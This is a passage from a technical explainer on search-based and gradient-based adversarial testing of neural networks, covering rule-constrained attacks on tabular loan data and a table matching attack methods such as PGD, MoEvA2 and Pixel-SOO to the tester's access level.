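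In this arrangement, search is mainly a safeguard. It may find most of the errors in a network with obfuscated gradients, but may add almost nothing when the gradients are usable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. A common test solves most of the problems described above, since every network is tested with the same attacks, limits and budgets. However, this test only measures resistance to small pixel changes, so a high score is little evidence that a network can handle unfamiliar handwriting or unusual viewpoints.

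### Tables whose columns must obey rules

The case for search is strongest when most changes to an input would produce one that could not exist. For example, a network might use a table of loan applications to predict which borrowers will repay. The number of accounts an applicant has open cannot exceed the number they have ever had, and both must be whole numbers. The table might also include the ratio of debt to income, which has to match the debt and income columns.

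Suppose an applicant has had 12 accounts, of which 9 are open, and the gradient indicates that more open accounts would change the prediction. A gradient step might raise the 9 to 14.6, which is not a whole number. Rounding to 15 fixes that but still exceeds the total of 12 accounts. Reducing the value to 12 satisfies both conditions, but the prediction may then change back. If the step also changes the debt, the attack has to recalculate the ratio that depends on it, which may undo part of the gain.

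A search can treat each rule as something to minimise. For the rule that open accounts must not exceed total accounts, the violation is

max(0, open − total),

which is 2 for an applicant with 14 open accounts out of 12 and 0 for any possible combination. This is branch distance again, applied to a rule about the data instead of a condition in a program. MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm for such data, minimises three scores: the probability of the correct class, the distance from the original row and the total violation of the rules. An impossible candidate can survive for a few rounds if it is close to being valid and scores well otherwise.

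Gradients are still useful here when the network is differentiable and violations of the rules are easy to repair. The Constrained Adaptive Attack starts with a version of PGD that corrects its steps to respect the rules, then runs MoEvA2, a slower search, on the rows where PGD fails. If PGD succeeds on 700 of 1,000 rows, MoEvA2 only has to run on the other 300.

Gradients cannot be used where the score has jumps or no derivative. Nesmachnow and Toutouh write that deterministic methods for searching latent spaces need little computation, but their results depend heavily on the starting point, they can get stuck in local optima, and they do not apply to functions without derivatives.

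### Matching the method to the task

The table starts from what the tester can access. Its suggestions for images with pixel limits have the most direct experimental support. Those for latent spaces, simulators and tabular data rest more on what each method needs to work.

| Access | Input and permitted change | Aim | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Images, small change to every pixel | Find as many errors as possible within a limit | PGD with several losses, then Square Attack as a check |
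| Weights | Images, no fixed limit | Find the smallest change that causes an error | Carlini–Wagner attack |
| Weights | Digits drawn as curves, or text | Find errors on new but natural inputs | Search guided by derivatives, such as XMutant |
| Probabilities | Images, small change to every pixel | Find errors with few queries | Search over groups of pixels, such as DeepSearch |
| Probabilities | Images, few changed pixels | Find an error quickly | Pixel-SOO |
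| Probabilities | Images, few changed pixels | Change as few pixels as possible | Pixel-MOO, followed by a clean-up |
| Probabilities and a generative model | Images that may change shape | Find errors on unfamiliar examples | Search in latent space, with people checking the labels |
| Probabilities and a simulator | Scenes without derivatives | Find difficult roads or viewpoints | Genetic algorithm on the simulator's settings |
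| Weights | Tables with rules | Find errors on possible rows | Constrained Adaptive Attack |
| Probabilities | Tables with rules | Find errors on possible rows | MoEvA2 |
| Labels only | Images | Find an error close to the seed | Search over directions, such as Opt-Attack |
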